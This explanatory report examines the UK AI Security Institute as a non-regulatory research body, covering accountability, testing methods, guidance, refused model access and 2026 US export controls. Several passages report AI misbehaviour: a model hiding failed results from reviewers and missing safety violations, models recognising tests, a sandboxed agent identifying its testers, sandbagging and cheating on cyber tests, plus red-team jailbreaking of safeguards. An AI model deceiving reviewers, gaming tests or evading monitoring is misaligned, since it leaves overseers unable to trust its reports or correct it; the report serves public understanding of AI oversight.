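# Can a research body that is not a regulator guide AI safety, and who is accountable?

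## How does a government research body differ from a regulator?

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and advises its government on their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have since set up something similar. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has more than a hundred technical staff. They examine frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), often before the developer releases it. AISI has no legal power over these developers, so they may ignore its findings or decline to share an unreleased model for testing.

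That makes AISI a research body, a publicly funded organisation that investigates and advises but cannot compel the people it studies. A regulator has the legal power to demand information, set or apply rules, and punish breaches. The two can look alike from outside because both employ specialists, publish advice and spend much of their time in meetings with industry. The difference matters mainly when a company refuses to cooperate.

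### What a regulator can do

British regulators get their powers from Acts of Parliament, and those powers vary a good deal between fields. Most regulators can demand information and inspect premises. Many write binding rules, or codes that courts take into account. Some issue licences that firms need before they can trade. An airline, for example, needs one from the Civil Aviation Authority, and the operator of a nuclear power station needs one from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Nearly all regulators can impose a penalty or ask a court for one, and the penalised firm can usually appeal.

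The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, is a convenient comparison with AISI. That law already applies to AI developers because they train their models on huge quantities of text, much of it about identifiable people. The Commissioner's office told reporters in August 2026 that it regularly supervises AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

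| Power | Information Commissioner | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can require a firm to supply information and documents | Can ask |
| Inspection | Can require access to premises, equipment and records | Tests models that developers lend it, or that anyone can use |
| Rules | Issues codes of practice; can order a firm to change or stop its use of personal data | Publishes research, testing tools and suggested good practice |
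| Licences | None: firms need no permit to handle personal data | None: it does not certify any model as safe |
| Sanctions | Fines | None |
| Appeal | A firm can challenge a notice or a fine before a tribunal | No orders, so nothing to appeal against |

Neither body issues licences. Licensing puts the burden on the firm, which cannot release its product without permission. No developer in Britain needs a public body's approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, so even the Commissioner mostly acts after release.

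The right to appeal a regulator's decisions shapes how regulators work. An official who may have to defend an order before a tribunal gathers evidence with that in mind, follows a set procedure and takes longer. Researchers without regulatory powers can publish a tentative result quickly and correct it soon after. They can also promise a company that what it tells them will not lead to a fine, which a regulator cannot promise. But a company that thinks AISI has tested its model badly cannot appeal to a tribunal, and neither can a member of the public who thinks AISI has been too lenient.

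### When a company refuses to hand over a safety test

Suppose a developer has tested a new model internally and will not share the results. The test measured how much the model would help a novice make a biological weapon and how easily users could get it to repeat private details about real people from its training data.

AISI's staff would want the weapons result. They can ask for it, explain why they need it and offer to keep it confidential. If the company still declines, they can try to run their own test, but before release they need the company's consent for that too. After release they can examine the public version, as any customer could, but by then the model is already in use. They can also warn ministers or publish what they know, including the company's refusal to cooperate, though publishing would damage a relationship their next test depends on. They can do little else, because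 AISI relies on the laboratories' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and changing this would take legislation.

The Commissioner would be interested in the private details. Under section 142 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the Commissioner can send the company an "information notice", a written demand for information the Commissioner reasonably requires to do the job. If the Commissioner suspects certain breaches of the law, the notice can go to any person, which would include an outside contractor who ran the test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended section 142 from information to documents, as Forbes Solicitors explain in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, so the company can no longer offer a summary in place of the test report. That power began on 20 August 2025, according to the table of commencement dates in Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since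 5 February 2026 the Commissioner has also been able to require a firm to supply a specially prepared report.

The company may appeal against the information notice to a tribunal. If it loses or does not appeal, and still does not provide the information, the Commissioner can ask a court to order disclosure and can also fine the company. Before imposing a fine, the Commissioner must give notice of the intention to do so, and must then consider factors such as the gravity of the failure, whether it was deliberate and how far the company has cooperated. Section 157 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* caps the fine for ignoring an information notice at £17.5 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of £10 billion would therefore face a maximum fine of £400 million.

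These are maximum fines, and the Commissioner has to keep any actual fine proportionate. Even so, a company that receives an informal request from the Commissioner knows that enforcement could follow. The Commissioner must also take the company's cooperation into account when setting a penalty. A company that cooperates with AISI may gain a safer product and a better reputation, but it gets no legal credit of this kind.

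However, the Commissioner could obtain only the half of the test report that concerns privacy, not the weapons result. An information notice has to serve the Commissioner's functions under data protection law, and a model's knowledge of pathogens is unrelated to them. AISI has specialists who could interpret the weapons result, but it has no means of obtaining it.

Ministers have generally answered questions about regulating AI by pointing to existing regulators. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", and mentioned data protection, competition and equality law. This approach works well for a bank that uses AI to turn down loans, because a regulator already supervises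 the bank, but less well for a danger that exists in the model before anyone puts it to a particular use. Ministers have since softened their position. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

The 2025 Act provides for a new Information Commission to take over all the functions of the regulator in this example, the Commissioner's office. In the Lords debate of March 2026 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026), a minister expected the handover later that spring but could not give an exact date. In August the office was still issuing statements under its old name.

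### Why the British government founded AISI without powers

The government chose not to give AISI regulatory powers. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government unit. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out its purpose and stated: "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." The department added that AISI would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

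The government thought it had to understand AI before it could regulate it well. Developers' ability to build powerful systems had outpaced anyone's ability to make them safe. The companies that made the leading models did most of the testing themselves, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required a government's involvement, because checking whether a model gives useful help with a weapon takes knowledge that governments keep secret.

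The department therefore gave the new body three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Information sharing would be voluntary. Competition law and worries about trade secrets discourage rival developers from telling each other what has gone wrong, but a neutral party could hear from all of them.

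Keeping such a body separate from regulation is defensible. In 2023 there were no settled methods for testing these models, and a regulator that enforced immature tests would have given them more authority than they deserved. The department conceded that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do and might fail to show that its safeguards work. The objection is that a temporary arrangement can become permanent. The paper presented AISI's research as a contribution to a future regulatory framework, but three years later AISI has grown a great deal and there is still no framework for frontier models.

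AISI was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its remit, at least on paper, because its founding document had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first things to test for. Kyle also set up a team on criminal misuse and instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere in the world, open or closed.

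### AISI's legal form and its place in government

Kyle could do all this with a speech and a letter because the AI Security Institute (AISI) has no separate existence in law. Its website describes it as a "directorate", a section of a government department, like a finance or policy team. No Act of Parliament created it or lists its duties, so it lacks what is called a statutory footing. Parliament could give it one by setting out its existence and duties in law, without giving it any power over companies.

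Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, ministers who want to let the Information Commissioner fine people for a new kind of failure must make regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. A minister needed nobody's approval to drop bias from AISI's work. This informality also let AISI's founders hire quickly and change direction as the models changed, and its staff liken it to a start-up inside government. But ministers make these arrangements by letter, so another minister can undo them the same way.

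Official pages differ on which department AISI belongs to. Its own website describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That description is in the footer of a page as recent as 30 November 2026, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). AISI's page on GOV.UK, the central government website, lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

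AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office. On 21 July 2026 Burnham, who had just become prime minister, reorganised the departments and split the science department's work among several others. The changes were to take practical effect that day "where possible", according to the ministerial statement that Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*. The government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists AISI among the responsibilities moving to the Cabinet Office. A press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specifies that AISI is moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines 10 Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's senior appointments, beginning with *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair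 of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The footer on AISI's website is out of date. Only the exact day on which staff and budgets moved remains uncertain, since "where possible" allows for some delay after 21 July.

### What accountability means

The founding paper promised "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI. People use "accountable" to mean anything from honest to well managed. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

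The refused safety test fits this pattern if the Commissioner is the one asking. The company is the actor and the Commissioner is the forum. The notice obliges the company to explain itself, and the Commissioner decides whether the explanation is adequate and may impose a fine. The Commissioner is then the actor in a second relationship, and has to justify the fine to a tribunal that can cancel it.

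Accountability requires all of these elements. A developer that publishes a safety report about its own model is being transparent, but publication alone does not submit the report to anyone with a duty to judge it. AISI can question a developer that agrees to answer, and its staff can judge the answers, but the developer has no duty to answer and AISI cannot impose a penalty based on that judgement.

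Bovens drew the line less strictly. In his account, the duty to explain may be informal, and bad publicity can count as a consequence. By that standard, a voluntary arrangement might hold a company to account, since a published AISI criticism could hurt the company if its customers and investors are nervous. But the company has a large say in whether there is any finding to publish, and it can withdraw from the arrangement when the questions become awkward. An accountability gap exists where no one has to explain a safety decision to a body that can impose consequences. Whether publicity is enough to close that gap depends on how companies have behaved when AISI or anyone else has criticised them.

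AISI is also an actor. It answers to a minister, who can redirect it, replace its leaders or cut its budget, and the minister answers to Parliament. In a small example of the minister answering to Parliament, Kyle wrote to the science committee to explain a decision already made. The committee could ask questions and criticise the decision but could not reverse it.

### Three ways to divide the work between companies and the state

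In pure self-regulation, a company or an industry sets its own rules, applies them and checks its own compliance. A developer regulates itself when it decides which dangers to test for, runs the tests and judges whether the results are good enough for release. It can also change its rules at short notice. The appeal of self-regulation is that the people who built a new model understand it best, but they also have the most to gain from releasing it.

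Self-regulation backed by law leaves much of the drafting and day-to-day checking to industry but gives a public authority the power to intervene. In data protection, for example, a trade association can write a code of conduct for its members and submit it to the Commissioner for approval. The Commissioner can refuse a weak code and act when a member breaks the law. When considering a fine, the Commissioner takes into account, among other things, whether the firm followed an approved code.

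Under direct regulation, a public body applies rules that Parliament or the body itself has made, and firms comply or face a penalty. The Commissioner's information notice and an aviation licence are both examples. Governments often mix these arrangements within one field, as they do in data protection. The European Union has made a single AI Office responsible for both expert assessment of AI models and enforcing the rules on them.

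Although AISI is a government body, its testing is part of pure self-regulation. The developer decides whether to submit a model and what to do about the results. Involving a capable outsider may still improve those decisions a good deal.

### Four tests of credibility

Legal power is one of several reasons to take a body seriously. Four tests apply equally well to a research institute, a regulator, a private evaluator and a company's safety committee.

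Competence comes first, because a body that does not understand the technology will do harm with any power it has. The evidence for competence is staff, money, equipment and a record of finding things that others missed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) looks strong on resources. Before its move to the Cabinet Office, it reported on its *About* page £66 million a year in funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity.

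A research body is independent if it is free from the influence of anyone who would prefer a particular answer. AISI doesn't sell AI, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But it needs AI companies' goodwill to get access to their models, and it needs the approval of ministers who have their own ambitions for the technology. It has also moved to a part of government that includes the AI Taskforce, whose job is to increase growth and spread AI through public services. Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, is also the Taskforce's security adviser. Holding both roles may help safety advice reach the people in charge of growth, or it may weaken that advice before it reaches them.

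To verify a claim is to check it without relying on the word of whoever made it. A tester's ability to do this depends on how long it has access and whether it can see the finished model or only a restricted version, and the developer's own test records or only a summary. Even a highly competent tester cannot examine a model it does not have.

The last difference is what happens to someone who ignores the body. The statute sets out the penalties the Commissioner can impose, including the percentage used to calculate fines. Any consequence for ignoring AISI has to come from others, such as customers, the press, investors or a minister who decides to legislate.

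A body can pass some of these tests and fail others, and failing one can make passing the others useless. In the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) used the history of factory inspection to argue that new laws are not enough and that a country needs institutions with deep expertise. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, but mill owners had little to fear from them because the state had nobody able to enforce them. In 1833 it therefore set up a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This history supports Narayan's point but complicates its use as a defence of AISI's position, because the inspectors also had the power to enter working mills, make regulations and fine owners.

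## How does an institute without legal powers influence AI companies?

AISI needs an invitation from a developer, whereas factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent. Its influence over the developer therefore depends on being useful. It finds weaknesses and reports them privately to the company, which would rather learn about them from a government laboratory than through a criminal's attack. AISI also influences companies less directly, by writing technical guidance that others can adopt or enforce and by advising ministers, who can warn the public and propose laws.

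### From an access agreement to a published result

The process starts when companies agree to give AISI access to their models. AISI's director said in March 2025 that companies share unreleased models because they want insight into any dangers in their software (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). Personal contact helped at the beginning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. More formal arrangements followed, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026, both listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

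The institute and the company also have to agree whether the company will switch off its safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If it doesn't, testers may have to bypass the safeguards to see what the model can do without them.

By February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before their release (pre-deployment testing). Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that October, explains the methods. Testers first work out how a model could contribute to harm. If the worry is that a beginner could get help with a weapon, they write questions a beginner would ask. They then measure what the model can do and, separately, how hard its safeguards are to defeat. A model with an expert's knowledge of pathogens is much more worrying if anyone can get past its refusals.

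AISI described three tiers of testing, using the quicker tests to decide where more intensive ones are needed. In the lightest tier, which is automated, the model answers sets of questions, which a second model grades using experts' marking schemes, or attempts computer-security puzzles in which it must find a hidden "flag". This takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the model seems worryingly more advanced than earlier ones, staff move to the second tier and spend another week or two tailoring their prompts and devising new attacks. The most intensive tier takes several weeks and involves outside specialists and sometimes a human uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI called the scheme a work in progress. On these timings, testing a model that caused concern at every stage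 would take more than a month, and the company could release it before the testers had finished.

AISI then reports its findings to the developer. The most useful findings are specific, such as an attack that got past the safeguards or a kind of openly harmful request that the model answered. These details have to stay confidential because they would help criminals as much as engineers. The developer decides whether to retrain the model, add a filter that blocks certain answers, or accept the risk as small enough. AISI can argue for a repair but cannot require one.

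Testers need to check each repair, because a patch that stops the reported attack may not stop a close variant. They again need the company's consent, and time is short before a launch. AISI has said that a better system would also test models after release whenever something important changed, such as when the developer connected a model to web search.

The last step is selective publication, in which AISI reports some results under the model's name and puts others into general statistics. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Canada's AI safety institute defends "selective disclosure". The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous test material and details of successful attacks. That is sensible, but it means outsiders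 can seldom follow a single weakness from discovery to repair.

### What the published results show

By October 2024 AISI had published results for four language models and had tested several others before release. The table lists some of the models it has since named.

| Model | AISI's publication | What AISI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | November 2024 | Joint test with the US institute before release |
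| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Joint test with the US institute before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Test of a pre-release version for behaviour its developer did not intend |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | Significant improvement in simulated multi-step cyber-attacks |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | Second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish |
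| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Weaker cyber skills than the leading closed American models |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | More unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, in simulations, than earlier OpenAI models |

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, of 18 December 2025, contains the main evidence that safeguards have improved. AISI's red-teamers, who play the attacker, timed how long they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. If finding a jailbreak had taken ten minutes on the older model, it would have taken less than seven hours on the newer one. That would put off a casual user, but a determined attacker could still do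 it in a day.

The comparison is between successive models rather than the same model before and after a fix. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards and their own staff working on them, so AISI's share of the improvement is unknown. The measure also relies on the hours a person would need to jailbreak a model. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so those hours are now a poor guide to how well a model is protected.

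Meanwhile, the models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records the first successes that year on tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. A developer can improve the safeguards on a closed model, which customers use through the company's own service, but has much less control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. In July 2026 the institute found that two recent open-weight models had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Better safeguards on closed models may therefore delay access to a dangerous skill by only about half a year.

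The UK government's press release credits AISI with helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems come into wide use, but gives no figure for either. A government factsheet on the same report says AISI's work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions". The clearest evidence of that would be a launch postponed because of an AISI finding, but the press release doesn't name one.

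The best-known case of a company holding back a model is weak evidence of AISI's influence. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's ability to find software flaws. The law firm Wiggin lists AISI among the selected users who received the model for testing as a result of that decision. This suggests that Anthropic decided to restrict the model before it had AISI's findings.

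The evidence is stronger that companies release models with known kinds of weakness. In a December 2025 press release, the government acknowledged that every system AISI had tested remained open to some form of bypass, and that protection varied between companies. Any of those systems on sale at the time therefore had such a weakness. The press release does not name the systems, so customers could not use it to choose a better-protected product.

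OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a more recent example of a public model with serious faults. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. When asked to review transcripts for known safety violations, the model missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Faisal does not say whether OpenAI had these results before the launch, so they do not prove that the company ignored a warning.

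In November 2026, three years after AISI began work, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed independent verification of safety claims and pre-release safety evidence among the gaps in Britain's approach.

### Why a test can find a danger but cannot rule one out

If a tester gets a model to give real help with a weapon, that one example proves the danger exists. A failed attempt proves much less, because another person might succeed with different wording, better tools or more time.

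Suppose testers try 1,000 requests, chosen at random from those that users will make, and get no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3 in 1,000. With a million similar requests a day, the model could still give up to 3,000 dangerous answers. Attackers are harder to allow for because, instead of choosing requests at random, they search for one that works and then repeat it.

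AISI's testers try to draw out a model's full ability by improving prompts, giving it extra training or connecting it to software tools. In 2024 they admitted that they were far from being able to claim they had found the limit of a model's ability. In 2026 AISI reported that standard tests cap the computing power available to an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) and that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears. A criminal group or a hostile state might use more computing power than the testers did. Expert testing also takes so much work that AISI's specialists usually tried each scenario only once.

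A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Despite the precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator. A model that can do this could in principle hide a skill during a test and use it later. Researchers call this sandbagging, and AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it.

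Errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In July 2026 AISI found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability, and a model that cheats may pass without having the skill the test was meant to measure. Testers cannot safely carry out a large-scale attack, so they use harmless substitutes and must show that success on the substitute predicts success in a real attack. Because of problems like these, AISI considered the science not developed enough in 2024 for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

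### Technical guidance without a mandate

Testing affects one model at a time, whereas published guidance can reach companies that have never worked with AISI. Days before announcing the institute, the UK government issued its first guidance for frontier developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which encouraged companies to publish their safety policies. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined later. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk reports, counted twelve companies with a published policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

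On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out its view of the practices and controls that developers most urgently need. The paper followed Burnham's September commitment to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI drew on three years of testing and on work with other technical authorities, including the US government's AI testing and standards centre, CAISI (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence).

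AISI's main argument is that risks now arise earlier, during development. A company may use a new model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, before offering it to customers. A pre-deployment test run just before launch comes too late to prevent an accident during those months.

The paper states that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI has no legal power to do so, but the statement shows that it wants companies to help develop the guidance. Their engineers know which controls work on systems that outsiders rarely see, and companies are more likely to follow advice they helped to write. However, companies are also likely to argue against advice that would slow them down.

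Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a paper on safety cases, an idea that AISI had promoted since August 2024. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI had published a template for part of one in November 2024 and an example for safeguards against misuse in May 2025. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and compares them with practice in aviation and nuclear power. AISI may have influenced OpenAI, but both could have borrowed the idea from those older industries.

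The guidance that the international network of institutes completed in July 2026 has a different audience. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It wrote mainly for third-party evaluators, organisations other than the developer that test models. The document covers how to

- define the purpose of a test and choose suitable benchmarks;
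- keep results comparable, both in how the model produces its answers and in how testers score them;
- keep improving the methods used to draw out a model's abilities;
- run the test, keep proper logs and deal with common faults.

The network intends this to complement existing advice, especially NIST AI 800-2, from the American standards agency. This work affects developers indirectly. If all evaluators record the same settings and score answers the same way, a company will find it harder to present a flattering result from an easy test as equal to a rival's result from a hard one. The network plans to work on AI agents next.

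AISI also gives away its tools. It released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, in April 2024, and added an Engineering Playbook in June 2026. It suggests that other organisations could use the playbook as a plan for "building their own AISI". People who use these tools also adopt some of AISI's choices about how to run a test.

### How guidance can become an obligation

Suppose AISI recommended that an outside team examine every frontier model for four weeks before release. A developer could ignore the advice, but a standards body might turn it into a technical standard that defines "outside team", "adequate access" and "significant change" to the model. The standard would still be voluntary, but precise enough for someone to check whether a company had met it.

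A bank buying an AI service could then make the standard a term of its contract. If the developer skipped the examination, the bank could sue for breach of contract or end the deal, without AISI's involvement. Governments can do the same when they buy AI services. RAND, an American research organisation, describes three ways to put AI security standards into practice: the state can enforce them on developers of high-risk models, allow only approved developers to supply federal agencies, or leave certification to an industry consortium. A government department's contract terms would influence only companies that wanted its business, whereas a law could bind every developer it covered.

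Publishing safety policies has already followed part of this path. The British government requested it in 2023, companies promised it in Seoul in 2024, and California required it in its 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), companies design their own safety practices under that law and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies can verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California's approach came from a report written for the state, so Britain at most helped make the practice normal.

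*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for involving bodies like AISI in developing these standards, because they combine technical expertise with a government's ability to bring people together. But a standard may fix a method in place before anyone knows whether it works. AISI's director warned in March 2025 against expecting mature standards while developers were already looking ahead to far more disruptive technology. The government now wants faster progress, and AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

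### Advice to ministers and the letter of 29 November

AISI's advice can reach the top of government quickly. Jade Leung was AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, while serving as AISI's chief technology officer. On 15 April 2026 two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming able to do work that had once required rare criminal expertise. They cited AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. AISI could not make Anthropic change the model, but through ministers it could urge thousands of possible victims to improve their defences.

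On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI development as a whole. They told him there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. This prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to passages in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

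The supporting figures in Faisal's account came from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Though they remained "highly uncertain", De Zoete and Burnikell feared that AI development could speed up while people's ability to monitor it weakened, potentially causing significant harm.

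The next day, Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Such a warning puts pressure on companies without ordering them to do anything. Investors and customers can ask executives how they intend to respond. Ministers can no longer claim that nobody told them, and MPs can ask them why they have not acted. A warning like this also carries less risk for AISI than criticism of a single developer.

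It is hard to tell how much the letter changed. On the day it was published, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement based on four principles, including independent checks on developers. But he had promised work on standards in September, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services. The letter probably strengthened a policy Burnham already favoured.

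AISI published the letter because Prime Minister Burnham asked it to, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A prime minister who found the advice inconvenient might have kept it private, and AISI has no statutory duty to publish that it could cite in response. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing by AISI. But the Financial Times had reported in September that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

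## What happens when access to a model is refused or delayed?

Anthropic was not the first developer to leave AISI without a new model to test. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to let AISI test their models before release, but by the following spring Politico reported that AISI had been unable to get some of them. In a report of 28 May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that, if the reports were true, the lack of access would undermine AISI's mission and "its ability to increase public trust in the technology", according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

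The committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team, Research Professional News reported. It asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested, whether developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had declined to do so. It also wanted ministers to name every company that had refused access and give its reasons. Bad publicity was the only penalty available, because breaking the Bletchley promise was not against the law. Computer Weekly asked the science department whether AISI had tested all the promised models and got no reply.

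In 2024 it was unclear whether companies would keep their promises, and by 2026 a company that wanted to do so also had to consider what the US government wanted.

### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It supplied Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. AISI had tested both before launch. The US government had also helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

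Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordering it not to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

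According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, and officials had described only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company said other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and fair. It obeyed this order even though it thought the order met neither condition.

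On 16 June a member of the House of Lords said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make the models unavailable to "any non-US citizens", according to the Hansard record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This was nearly right, but the order came from the Commerce Department and covered slightly fewer people than the speaker claimed. The department's definition of a foreign national excludes lawful residents of the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The order still affected many more people than it covered, because Americans lost both models too, as the minister pointed out in reply. Anthropic's statement confirms that the company acted the same day but does not mention a 90-minute deadline.

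The Commerce Department lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of named organisations, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. All the organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The timeline in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, shows that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after the order.

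The order came too late to affect AISI's pre-release tests of these models. But the definition of a foreign national includes organisations from outside the United States, so on its face the order applied to AISI too. The minister assured the Lords that AISI had tested both models, but did not say whether it still had access to them. AISI could have helped during those eighteen days, because Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a weakness in Fable's safeguards was, and AISI had recently spent weeks attacking those safeguards.

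Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Soon afterwards, the administration also got OpenAI to limit a release by asking. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff about plans for a limited rollout. Altman wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model", but OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 the next day. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

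### The request of September 2026

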